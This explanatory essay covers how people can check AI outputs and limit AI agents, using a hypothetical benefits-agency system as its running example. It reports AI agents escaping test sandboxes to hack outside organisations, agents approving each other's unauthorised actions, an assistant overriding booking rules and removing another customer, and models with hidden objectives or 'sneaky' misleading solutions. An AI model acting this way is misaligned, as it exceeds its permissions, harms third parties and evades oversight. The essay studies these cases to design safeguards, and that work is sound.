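Developers often have the system explain its answer to help the person checking it. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a person's decisions only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer. Many systems instead mark the words or figures that most influenced their recommendation. If version 4.2 marks "irregular earnings" on a refused application, the caseworker learns what influenced the refusal but not whether it was right. If it shows the payslip next to the $820 it read, she can see that the correct figure is $320.

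Fok and Weld listed 29 tasks from earlier studies in which an AI advised a person. In five of them, the explanation let the person verify the AI's answer, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone. In 21 others it did not, and there was no such gain. In the last three, the pair also did better than either alone, but so did people who saw only the AI's answer and its confidence.

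This pattern is striking, but there are only five cases, and Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were known. One of the five, *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022), is a series of maze experiments. It is stronger evidence than the list because the researchers themselves varied how hard checking was.

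The researchers recruited 731 people online to solve mazes. Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI suggested the right one 80% of the time, about as often as people found it alone. Some participants also saw the AI's path through the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall. The researchers measured *overreliance*, the share of wrong suggestions that people accepted.

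| What the researchers varied | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the maze | 340 | A highlighted path clearly reduced overreliance only in the largest mazes |
| Highlighted path or written directions ("left, up, right") | 340, half of them from the first study | Written directions led to more overreliance, and did no better than no explanation |
| How visible the mistake was | 286, of whom 31 were new | None of the 15 people whose path turned blue after crossing a wall accepted a wrong answer |
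| Bonus of 1 cent or 50 cents per correct maze | 114 | The larger bonus reduced overreliance |
| How much people would pay for an explanation | 76 | They valued it more in harder mazes and when it was easier to follow |

People seem to check when checking is much easier than doing the task themselves and when they gain from being right. The first study is weaker evidence for this than its summary suggests. In the largest mazes, the estimated benefit of the highlighted path was 1.74 on the statistical model's scale (95% interval 0.89 to 2.76). In the smallest mazes, the estimate was only 0.16, but its interval (−1.68 to 2.17) includes 1.74, so the path may have helped in the smallest mazes too.

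A caseworker's job is also harder than the participants' in two ways. Every wrong answer from the simulated AI came with a visibly broken path, whereas a real system can give a plausible explanation for a wrong answer. Participants also had good reason to keep looking, because one suggestion in five was wrong.

### Solutions written for a weaker checker

Developers can also train a model to write answers that are easier to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues tried this at OpenAI with grade-school maths problems with known answers (*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, 2024).

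They first trained a model only to get the right answer. It solved more problems, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. They then trained it against a much smaller model, in repeated rounds:

1. The small model, the verifier, learns to predict whether a solution is correct.
2. The large model writes solutions in one of two roles. In the "helpful" role, it earns rewards for correct solutions that convince the verifier. In the "sneaky" role, it earns them for wrong solutions that convince the verifier.
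3. A new verifier trains on solutions from the earlier rounds, including the sneaky ones.

To find out whether this also helped people, the researchers gave 75 contractors 45 seconds per solution and collected 15,983 judgements. The contractors were slower and less accurate on solutions from the model trained only for right answers. On the helpful solutions, they became faster and more accurate from round to round. By the end, they judged these as well as they had judged the original model's solutions, although the model now solved substantially more problems than the original. It still solved fewer than the model trained only for right answers, a gap the researchers call a "legibility tax".

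The flaws in sneaky solutions can be hard for a hurried checker to spot. One solution uses tidy, sensible steps to calculate how much paint two flatmates need, but gives 1,150 ÷ 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, so the flatmates buy four gallons when three would be enough. The contractors seemed to get worse at spotting such flaws in later rounds, but tiredness could explain this, because the result comes from a pilot in which ten people saw the rounds in order over a month.

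A caseworker with six minutes per file is a weaker checker in much the same sense, so the method could help the agency. But it needs many training examples with known answers, which are easy to get for arithmetic but hard for questions such as whether a blurred photograph is adequate evidence. Its success also depended on the verifier's size. It worked when the verifier had about a thousandth of the large model's computing power, and failed when the verifier had a ten-thousandth or when the two were equal.

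### Whether the cited source supports the answer

A citation should make checking quick, because the reader only has to read one passage. *When fluency outpaces provenance* separates three questions about a citation: whether the source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is good enough for the reader's purpose.

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, focused on the second question. Their program, SourceCheckup, splits an answer into separate statements and compares each with the sources the model cited. *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024), an earlier version of the work, reports that the program's verdicts agreed with the consensus of three doctors 88% of the time. They tested seven models on 800 medical questions. In between 50% and 90% of responses, the cited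 sources did not fully support the answer. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements lacked support.

In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested 14 newer models as research agents, which search the web and write reports with citations. Among the leading companies' models, at least 94% of links worked and more than 80% led to a page on the right topic, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the factual claims. Longer searches lowered the share of claims that were supported. When GPT-5.4 could use its search tools only twice, its sources supported 79% of its claims, but when it could use them 150 times, they supported 17%. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 80% to 58%. The links still worked and the topics still matched, so a reader who only checks that a link opens a page on the right subject learns very little about whether the claim is correct.

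Other measurements are less alarming. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites one benchmark on which citation accuracy ranged from 78% to 94%, and another on which the best system scored 65% for citation quality. Some of the disagreement probably comes from scoring rules. Onweller and colleagues used an AI judge that failed a fact whenever it was uncertain, and they manually reviewed only 50 to 100 of its judgements. They also applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, which may include sentences it was not meant to cover. Both rules would lower the scores. But even at 94% accuracy, about six citations in a report with 100 would not support their claims, and the reader would not know which ones.

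A claim can be true even if its citation is wrong. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that a substantial share of claims had support in a different source cited in the same answer, and some in a page that the system had found but never cited. Claims with no support in any of these sources were less accurate. A bad citation is therefore a reason to check other sources, which takes time that the citation was meant to save.

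### How often people look

Most people do not open the source. Google places an AI-written summary, called an AI Overview, above some search results. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) found that people clicked on a source cited in the summary in 1% of visits to pages that had one. In the chatbot study *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), ChatGPT's users were the most active, but they hovered over only about 22% of references and clicked on about 12%.

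Skipping the check may often be sensible. Someone who looks up an actor's age loses almost nothing if the answer is wrong, so even a ten-second check may not be worth doing. A click is also an imperfect measure of checking, because people can click without reading or check somewhere else.

More worryingly, people don't seem to check more when the answers are worse. In the chatbot study, participants often accepted answers without looking at the references even when the references were less accurate, and they remained satisfied. In logs from a scientific research tool, users clicked citations more often in reports that an AI judge had rated highly (*Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools*, 2026). The effect is tiny, but we would expect the opposite if people clicked because they were suspicious.

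Professionals have other ways to check. Family doctors interviewed for *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care* said they relied on their own knowledge and gut feeling, reread the output, asked the model further questions or looked at its sources. Gut feeling works for answers that look strange, but it would not catch an income of $820 where the payslip shows $320, since both are ordinary amounts.

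People's accounts of their own checking also call for some caution. *GhostCite* (2026) surveyed 97 researchers about how they handle references, and three said both that they often copied references without checking and that they meticulously verified every field.

### Review at a company that doubled its output

An employer can require people to check. In many software companies, a developer submits each code change as a *pull request*, which colleagues are supposed to review before merging it into the product. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of one mid-sized company told its engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests within a year.

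*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers there and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The output figure below covers the 564 developers who were active for at least three months.

| Measure | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer each month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
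| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |

The number of pull requests at the company roughly tripled, while the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to read. The typical reviewer still wrote about three commented reviews a month but approved twice as many pull requests without comment as before.

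No obvious problems appeared. Reverts, which are pull requests that reverse an earlier change, fell slightly as a share of all pull requests. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. The lost human review may not have been catching much, or the AI reviewers may have replaced it well.

The revert rate could also stay flat while quality falls, because people reverse a change only after somebody notices a fault. Suppose 2% of changes have a serious fault and people notice half of them, so they reverse 1% of changes. If the share with faults then doubles to 4%, but people read less of the code and notice only a quarter of the faults, they still reverse 1%. The merge rate is an even weaker measure of quality, since reviewers who approve everything will merge everything. He and colleagues take their results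 as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but acknowledge that these measures miss undiscovered defects and code that will be hard to maintain. The company could learn more by having experienced engineers thoroughly recheck a random sample of merged changes from before and after the target.

Reviewers did check AI-written code, but the problem was that they had too much to read. Compared with other changes by the same author in the same month, AI-written changes were about as likely to get a human review, drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to merge once review began.

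The evidence from public software projects is similar but less uniform. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI projects from 224 organisations and found that people reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI use. The review rate was typically 8 percentage points lower for those with signs of AI use, but the gap disappeared when weighted by contributor, so a few very active people may account for it. For contributors classed as "fleet operators", apparently those running many AI agents at once, the rate was below 30%. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written by a person with AI were closed without explicit review.

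### Making checks cheaper

Putting the image of the payslip next to the figure the system read would lower the cost of each check, unlike reminding caseworkers to be careful. If it cuts a check from six minutes to one, each check would cost 67 cents and break even at an error rate of about 0.17% instead of 1%.

For written answers, designers can put the evidence just as close to the claim. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) describes chatbot designs that let readers click a citation or highlighted phrase to open the relevant source excerpt. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* proposes splitting medical answers into single facts so that a reader can trace and correct each one. A better display may not be enough by itself. *Seeing to Think?* (2026) compared four ways of showing sources to people writing essays with a chatbot.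 The design affected how the writers read, but they cited an average of between 5.4 and 5.5 sources in every version.

People who see the AI's answer first tend to stay close to it, so the order also matters. The caseworker could type in the income from the payslip before the screen shows the system's figure, and the software could flag any difference. This takes more of her time and she may resent it. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier study of methods that forced people to think for themselves. Participants did best with the methods they liked least, and the methods led them to reject more wrong advice, but also more correct advice.

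The managers can also focus the checking on decisions where mistakes do the most harm. If 1,000 of the 5,000 decisions in a month are refusals, a six-minute check of every refusal takes 100 hours, compared with 500 hours for every decision. Caseworkers would still need to check a random sample of approvals, since an approved claim can be underpaid.

Finally, the managers need to know whether the checks work. They could slip 50 files with known mistakes into the month's work and have the software withdraw them before any letter goes out. If caseworkers find 40, their true catch rate for such mistakes is probably between 67% and 89%, though real errors may be harder to spot. The planted files also give caseworkers something to find when real errors are rare. If the catch rate keeps falling, the managers should give each caseworker fewer files to check, or stop counting her approval as a safeguard.

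## Limiting what an unverified system may do

Even after all these checks, version 4.2 may have a fault that nobody has found, and a tired caseworker may approve its mistakes. The managers can still limit what the system can do. If it has no permission to change a claimant's bank details, no bug, hidden objective or instruction slipped into a scanned letter can make it send her rent money to another account.

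### From trusted networks to zero trust

This approach comes from office networks. Companies used to guard the edge of the network and trust whatever was inside it. John Kindervag's *No More Chewy Centers* (2010), a report for the research firm Forrester, compares such a network to an M&M, with a hard shell and a soft centre. One of his examples is Philip Cummings, who worked on the help desk of a firm that supplied software to credit bureaus. Cummings had the passwords of the bureaus' clients, and criminals offered him $60 for each credit report. He left the job in 2000, but the thefts continued until 2002 and affected about 30,000 people. The credit bureaus never noticed, and the scheme was discovered only when Ford's finance company, one of their customers, checked its bills.

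Kindervag called his alternative "zero trust". It has three rules: secure every connection, wherever it comes from; give people only the access their job requires; and inspect and log all traffic. He thought "trust but verify" had become a joke in his profession because security staff trusted by default and verified very little.

*Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020) turned the idea into guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It advises organisations to assume that an attacker is already inside the network. It compares the older approach to an airport, where passengers pass one security checkpoint and everyone in the boarding area is then trusted. Zero trust makes that trusted area as small as possible by moving the checkpoint close to each thing that needs protection.

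They wrote their seven principles, which they describe as an ideal, for networks of people and devices. The principles also fit AI agents, which are systems that take actions as well as answer questions.

| Principle | For the agency's system |
|---|---|
| Treat every data source and service as something to protect | Claimants' files, the payment software and the letter printer each need their own permission |
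| Secure all communication, wherever it comes from | A request from inside the agency gets the same checks as one from outside |
| Grant access for one session, with the least privilege the task needs | Permission to read one claimant's file does not open the next |
| Let the decision depend on current circumstances | The agency refuses if the system suddenly asks for 400 files in an hour |
| Monitor the condition of every device and program | The system gets no access unless attestation shows that it is version 4.2 |
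| Check identity and permission before allowing access, and keep rechecking | A permission can end in the middle of a task |
| Collect information and use it to improve security | Staff study refused requests and remove permissions the system never uses |

### How a request would work

Suppose version 4.2 needs a claimant's file to draft a decision.

1. The system asks to open the file.
2. A separate program, the gatekeeper, checks which system is asking and whether the agency has assigned it that application.
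3. If so, the gatekeeper issues a permission to read that one file for ten minutes.
4. The gatekeeper records the request and its answer in a log that the system cannot change.

An engineer can check the gatekeeper's rules without understanding the model, as with the contract's claim about filing, but the managers do depend on the gatekeeper working.

The system also needs its own identity. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post on AI agents, warns that people commonly give agents their own passwords. If a caseworker did that and the system refused a claimant, the log would attribute the refusal to her. The post recommends giving each agent its own credentials, tied to the person or system operating it. It also warns against long-lived keys that work for anyone who obtains them; access that expired after ten minutes would have been much less useful to Cummings's criminal partners.

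Official guidance for agents is still incomplete. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) set out NIST's plan to apply zero trust and existing identity standards to agents, and asked for help with the difficult parts, including how to set the least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict. This is a serious problem for a general assistant that might need any file in the office, but it is easier to solve for version 4.2, which does the same few tasks every day.

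They also asked how to make agents keep tamper-proof logs of their actions and intent. The gatekeeper can record what version 4.2 asked to do but not why, so any statement of intent in the log would be the system's own account. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the draft drew over 600 formal responses, but the project's official page, NCCoE's *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still lists the work as "Soliciting Comments".

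In May 2026, security agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand published broader advice, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. In its summary, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) tells organisations to introduce agents in stages, limit them to low-risk tasks, strictly restrict their privileges, monitor them constantly and maintain human oversight. Refusing someone's housing payment is not a low-risk task, so under this advice the system should draft refusals and a person should decide whether to file them.

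### The agency's permissions

The managers sort the system's possible actions by how much harm a mistake would do and how easily staff could undo it.

| Action | Rule | What the rule costs |
|---|---|---|
| Read the current application and draft a decision | Allowed alone | Almost nothing |
| Ask the claimant for a missing document | Allowed alone, once per application | A claimant who sends the wrong page waits for a caseworker to ask again |
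| File a decision to pay | Needs approval from a caseworker, who compares the payslip with the system's figure | About one minute of her time, and a wait until she is at work |
| File a refusal | Needs approval from a caseworker after a full check | About six minutes, and the same wait |
| Open another claimant's file | Impossible | The system cannot notice that two people sent the same payslip |
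| Change bank details | Impossible | A caseworker has to do it |
| Search the web | Impossible | A caseworker has to look up outside facts, such as whether a landlord is registered |
| Change its own permissions or the log | Impossible | Some of the supplier's repairs need an agency engineer |

With 1,000 refusals among the month's 5,000 decisions, approvals take about 167 hours, or about one caseworker's working month. If deciding an application from scratch takes 45 minutes (an invented figure), all 5,000 would take 3,750 hours, so approvals use up less than 5% of the time the system could save. The delay may matter more, because a decision the system drafts in seconds on Friday evening has to wait until Monday, which is a long time for someone behind on rent.

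"Impossible" here means that the gatekeeper blocks the request. Telling the system not to open other files is much weaker, because the system might ignore or misunderstand the instruction. Two incidents in 2026 show why this difference matters.

### When the limits were not there

In July 2026, OpenAI tested several models on difficult hacking tasks in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that were supposed to have no internet access. The models got out and broke into Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the sandboxes could reach an internal service that OpenAI's projects shared, and that service could reach the internet. OpenAI had tested the sandbox, but the models found previously unknown flaws in the shared service. The shared service was a boarding area in Rose and colleagues' sense, because one failure there gave access to everything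 beyond it.

OpenAI attributes much of the behaviour to attempts to cheat. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on an improvised message board were among them. The agents rarely gave up. Version 4.2 should therefore be able to return an application marked "cannot decide", so that it doesn't have to guess or look for a way around its permissions when a payslip is unreadable.

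The agents also accepted permission from one another. One hesitated because an action against Hugging Face seemed unauthorised, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO". A gatekeeper that checks identities would have rejected that approval, since the agent had no authority to give it.

OpenAI says that its monitors for reading models' written reasoning were not running on these tests. With hindsight, it believes that the version it had in August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. Even without the monitors, staff had seen agents using the message board and reaching the internet in late May, but the people who handled a related security incident in July did not know how serious this was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs. OpenAI had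 asked its outside assessors, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), so the account of May comes mainly from OpenAI.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which Claude was told that it had no internet access. It did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that ran the test environment, and neither had checked. Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations, in most cases while treating them as part of the exercise.

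Anthropic found the incidents by reviewing records of 141,006 test runs. It began the review on 23 July and had identified all three incidents by the next day. The earliest dated from April, so the evidence had been in the records for months, but nobody had looked for it. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact had not noticed anything either.

Of the three models involved, one continued after recognising that its target was real, another reasoned its way back to the conclusion that it was in a simulation, and the newest stopped. Anthropic cautions that three cases are too few to show that newer models behave better. A working block on internet access would have protected the outside organisations from all three models and from OpenAI's agents. Zero trust appeals to someone without evidence about a model's motives mainly because this protection does not depend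 on them.

OpenAI's limits failed even though the company had tested them, so the agency shouldn't rely on a single barrier. The agency also has Anthropic's problem. Version 4.2 runs in somebody else's data centre, so the agency can control which of its own files the system opens but depends on the data centre to block connections to the rest of the internet. Before the first real application arrives, an engineer should try to make a forbidden connection from the system's own machine and confirm that it fails. The engineer should repeat the test after every change to the machines or the network.

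### Harm within the permissions

A system can also do harm without breaking any of its limits. In August 2026, an AI assistant in Australia tried to book gym classes for its user. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) reports that the assistant changed the booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not explicitly approved this, and the assistant couldn't reverse it. A gatekeeper could have stopped the assistant from touching other people's bookings, but only if someone had thought to write a rule against it.

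Version 4.2 could cause trouble even with a permission that seems harmless, such as asking for documents. If it asked every disabled claimant for one more medical letter, it would delay their payments without refusing anybody, and every request would be within the rules. Someone reading the log would notice this only by comparing how often the system asked disabled claimants and other claimants for documents. The managers need to schedule that comparison, because the gatekeeper checks each request separately.

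*Back to the Future* warns that people who get too many approval requests develop "consent fatigue" and start clicking "allow" without thinking, much as reviewers stop looking when errors are rare. Attackers already exploit this by sending someone login requests until she accepts one. If version 4.2 asked a caseworker for approval before opening each file as well as before filing each decision, it would double her 5,000 monthly approvals and probably make her less careful with the ones that matter. The gatekeeper should settle routine requests by rule. NIST also mentions "flight plans", sets of actions that a person approves in advance so that the agent doesn't have to keep asking.

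Limits also prevent some useful work. A system with access to multiple files could compare them and might catch a fraudster who uses one payslip for ten claims. If the agency never grants that access, it loses this benefit, even if the system would have used the access well.

### Relaxing the limits

People usually reply that limits need not be permanent. GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence* reports official advice to increase autonomy only as confidence and assurance mature. The agency would need to decide in advance what evidence would justify each new permission.

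Suppose the managers want to let the system file decisions to pay without approval. They could first have caseworkers decide 300 applications for which the system has drafted a decision to pay, without seeing the drafts, and then investigate every difference. This would be better evidence than counting how often caseworkers change the drafts, since a caseworker who has stopped reading them changes nothing. If the system made no mistakes on the 300 applications, the managers could be about 95% confident that its error rate on such cases is below 1%, by the same arithmetic as for the random proof challenges. To be as confident that the rate is below 0.1%, they would need about 3,000 applications without a mistake.

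They could then start with a small daily allowance:

claimants affected ≤ decisions filed alone per day × working days until someone notices

At 200 decisions a day, a fault that staff discover after ten working days could affect 2,000 claimants. An allowance of 25 a day would reduce that to at most 250, whatever the cause of the fault. The managers can therefore gather evidence about the new permission without first proving that the system is safe.

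A good record under tight limits doesn't prove that the system will behave well without them. The record covers only decisions that the system drafted for a person to review, and a model with a hidden objective might behave well until that review stops. Caseworkers should therefore keep deciding a random sample of cases independently after the limits are loosened. The record also covers only version 4.2, so a new version should start again with the original permissions.

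The managers should also write down which results would bring a limit back, because staff used to faster decisions will be reluctant to slow down. OpenAI adopted a rule of this kind after July. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If the agency did the same, a false alarm would delay some payments by a few hours, but a real fault would stop spreading while staff investigated.

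Some limits should stay in place however good the system's record becomes. For example, letting the system change bank details would save a caseworker a few minutes, but one mistake could leave a claimant without her rent money.

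## Whether checking can keep up with more capable systems

The supplier will eventually offer version 5. Suppose it reads a claimant's whole history, applies rules that most caseworkers have forgotten, and gives ten pages of reasons for each decision. It makes fewer mistakes than version 4.2, but they are harder to find because its decisions rely on facts and rules that the person checking them may not know. The managers need to know which of their checks would still work.

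Some checks would keep up with more capable systems, because many answers are easier to check than to find. Someone who could never solve a hard sudoku can check a finished one in a few minutes, however clever the solver was, by making sure that no row, column or box repeats a digit.

### How random questions expose a lie

In 1985 the computer scientists Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced the *interactive proof*, in which a verifier with limited computing power questions a prover that has unlimited power and may be lying. The verifier's main advantage is the ability to ask random questions, which the prover cannot predict.

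Suppose a colour-blind man has two pens that look the same to him, and a friend tells him that one is red and the other green. He puts them behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them to her and asks whether he swapped them. She can always tell if the colours differ, but if they are the same she has to guess, and her chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is about one in a million. Twenty correct answers in a row would therefore give him strong evidence that the colours differ, even though he cannot see the difference himself.

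A verifier can also use random questions to check a calculation that is too long to repeat. For example, if x and y can each be 0 or 1, the formula g(x, y) = 2x + 3xy + y has four possible inputs, and the four results add up to 9. The prover claims that they add up to 10.

1. The verifier asks for the formula that remains after adding up the results for y = 0 and y = 1, with x left open. The correct answer is 7x + 1, but its values at x = 0 and x = 1 add up to 9. To defend the claim of 10, the prover sends 8x + 1.
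2. The verifier picks a random value for x, say 5. The false formula gives 41 and the correct one 36, so the prover now has to defend 41.
3. The verifier asks for the formula with x = 5 and y left open. The correct answer is 16y + 10, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 36. The prover needs 41 and sends 21y + 10.
4. The verifier picks a random value for y, say 7. The false formula gives 157. The verifier calculates g(5, 7) himself, gets 122 and rejects the claim.

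A prover who lies in one round must lie again in the next, unless the verifier happens to pick the point where the prover's false line crosses the true one. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so this almost never happens if the verifier chooses from a large enough range. The method saves no work with two inputs, but with 100 inputs the verifier can check a sum of about 10³⁰ results using only 100 rounds and one calculation of his own.

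In 1990 Adi Shamir, building on other researchers' work, used this method to prove that IP = PSPACE. This means that a fast verifier can check the answer to any problem a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long the computer would take.

The theorem applies only to precisely stated problems. The random questions work because the formula determines the right answer to each one, even an odd one such as what happens when x is 5. No such formula exists for "Is this blurred photograph adequate evidence of income?" or for most of the questions people ask AI systems. The theorem also puts no limit on the prover's computing power, so a real system might be able to solve a problem but lack the computing power to produce the proof.

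### Debate between models

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed *debate* as a way to extend the idea to questions that need human judgement. Two AI models argue about an answer and narrow their disagreement until a person can settle what is left. If version 5 refuses a claimant because she moved out in March, a second model might object that the letter the first model relied on is about her sister. The caseworker then only has to read the name on the letter.

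A dishonest debater can break an easy question into parts that are too hard for either side. The honest debater may know that the argument contains a mistake but be unable to find it. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) report in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* that such arguments arose naturally in earlier experiments.

One paper on AI debate proposes that one debater, Alice, split her claim into parts, and the other, Bob, estimate how likely each part is to be true. Alice must then show that one of his estimates is wrong. If she has hidden a mistake so well that neither of them can find it, Bob can give every part a low estimate, and she loses because she cannot show which estimate is too low. The method also rejects correct arguments whose conclusions would change if the estimates changed slightly. An early version of the paper had an error in its main theorem,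 which three of its authors later found and fixed.

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, give a simpler method. Suppose Alice claims that most published papers on a subject support some assumption, and says that two-thirds of them do. If she is wrong about the majority, at least a sixth of all the papers must be ones she has misdescribed. Bob picks a paper at random from those she says support her, and has at least a one in four chance of finding a false one:

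(1/6) ÷ (2/3) = 1/4

Bob will probably expose her by checking a few papers at random, however many there are. But if she claims that only 50 of 99 papers support her, one false claim would be enough to remove her majority, and Bob would have to check all 50 to rule that out. The rules therefore let him win by objecting that her argument is too sensitive to a single error.

Debates save more work when the papers' own claims rest on further evidence. If an argument has three levels, each claim splits into 99 parts, and a debate has a one in four chance of following the lie at each level, then one debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching it. About 190 debates would catch it 95% of the time. Checking everything would mean examining 970,299 parts. Li and colleagues also prove that no method can do much better if it uses only people's answers and assumes nothing about how they reach them.

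All this theory assumes the person judges the last small point correctly. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) raises the further problem that an AI's advantage over people probably comes less from computation than from facts it has learned and they have not. If the disagreement comes down to one of those facts, the caseworker may have no way to settle it.

Experiments with debate have had mixed results. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested it on programming and logic problems. Debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and most of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), where the debaters were in training, a rebuttal did help a weakened judge, raising its accuracy almost to that of a stronger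 judge without a rebuttal. However, the second debater could easily sway the judge.

In many of these experiments, a weaker AI model stands in for a human judge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports what its title says, so experiments with AI judges may underestimate how much debate would help a caseworker. Debate is still a poor reason to remove her, because *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) assumes that the stakes are low, and refusing someone's housing payment is not a low-stakes decision.

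### Guaranteed safe AI

Engineers could also try to prove, before a system acts, that its action is very unlikely to do harm. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a family of such approaches with three components:

- **World model:** a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect the world.
- **Safety specification:** a precise statement of which effects are acceptable.
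- **Verifier:** a program that produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or that its chance of failing to do so is below some limit.

For a system that runs a power grid, the world model might describe how current flows when a line fails, and the specification might forbid overloading any line. A gatekeeper would block every instruction without a valid proof. Nobody would have to understand the AI system, and a more capable one could write its own proofs.

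Dalrymple and colleagues compare this to the history of bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade. Better theory helped bring the failure rate below 0.4% a decade.

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, call proof "the only path" to controlling AI that matches or exceeds people at everything. No system, however intelligent, can prove something false, and anyone can check a proof with little computing power. They therefore want graphics chips, drones and machines that make DNA to operate only when given a proof of safety. In their plan, neural networks would mostly help to discover methods and write programs, and those programs would then carry out the tasks.

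A guarantee is only as good as the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple case in which the model has at most a chance ε of being wrong at each of n steps:

chance that the specification holds in reality ≥ (1 − ε)ⁿ

A flawless proof covering 1,000 steps guarantees only a 37% chance of safety if the model may be wrong once in 1,000 steps, and 90% if it may be wrong once in 10,000.

### Dickson's objections and the replies

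Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* (2024) argues that strong guarantees about AI in the physical world are not coming soon. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by Nora Ammann, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, answers Dickson and other critics.

| Dickson's objection | Proponents' reply |
|---|---|
| Nobody can model the physical world completely enough. In 2022, simulating 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell was at the limit of research. | A cautious model can be correct without being complete. It can state that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting the temperature. (Ammann) |
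| Nobody can specify harm. Even a genuine photograph can mislead people when someone shows it out of context. | Engineers can specify something narrower, such as that a DNA machine makes only sequences on an approved list. (Omohundro) |
| A proof holds for the machine it describes, and a buyer cannot easily tell whether the machine in front of her matches the description. | A monitor can compare the running system with the model and switch to a safer backup when they differ. (Ammann) |

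Dickson's best example is the Perseverance lander, which reached Mars in 2021. Engineers had used formal verification to rule out certain faults in its software, but the proof did not cover the landing itself, or even a defective transistor in the lander's computer. He cites an estimate that software accounts for about 20% of the risk of failure on Mars missions, so no proof about the code would cover the other 80%.

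Ammann's reply about cautious models is persuasive when caution doesn't have too many drawbacks. She argues that we can show a virus cannot infect people without simulating a human body, by showing that none of the virus's proteins can get it into a human cell. She concedes that this test would reject some useful gene therapies. It would also cover only one kind of harm. Dickson points out that someone could insert a dangerous sequence into a cell by gene editing.

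Omohundro's approved list avoids the need to define harm, but a biosafety board would still have to decide which sequences to put on it. The proof would show only that the machine follows the list.

The two sides are closer than the titles suggest. Dickson expects formal verification to keep improving software, and Ammann does not think guaranteed safe AI suits chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended. She recommends it for areas that science understands well, such as power grids and supply chains. One critic complained under her post that advocates defend the idea's feasibility by talking about such narrow areas, but defend its importance by saying that current or near-future AI needs rigorous guarantees. That complaint seems fair. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, also welcomes verified software but doesn't accept it as a substitute for work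 on AI safety.

To guarantee that no decision leaves a family hungry, the agency would need a model of the family's savings, relatives and landlord. Guaranteeing that every payment follows the published rules takes only the rules and the facts on file, but a family could still go hungry if the rules are harsh.

### ARIA's change of plan

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded this approach since 2024 through its *Safeguarded AI* programme, which has a budget of £59 million, according to the programme's page. Dalrymple, the programme's first director, set out to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees. He hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind gatekeepers.

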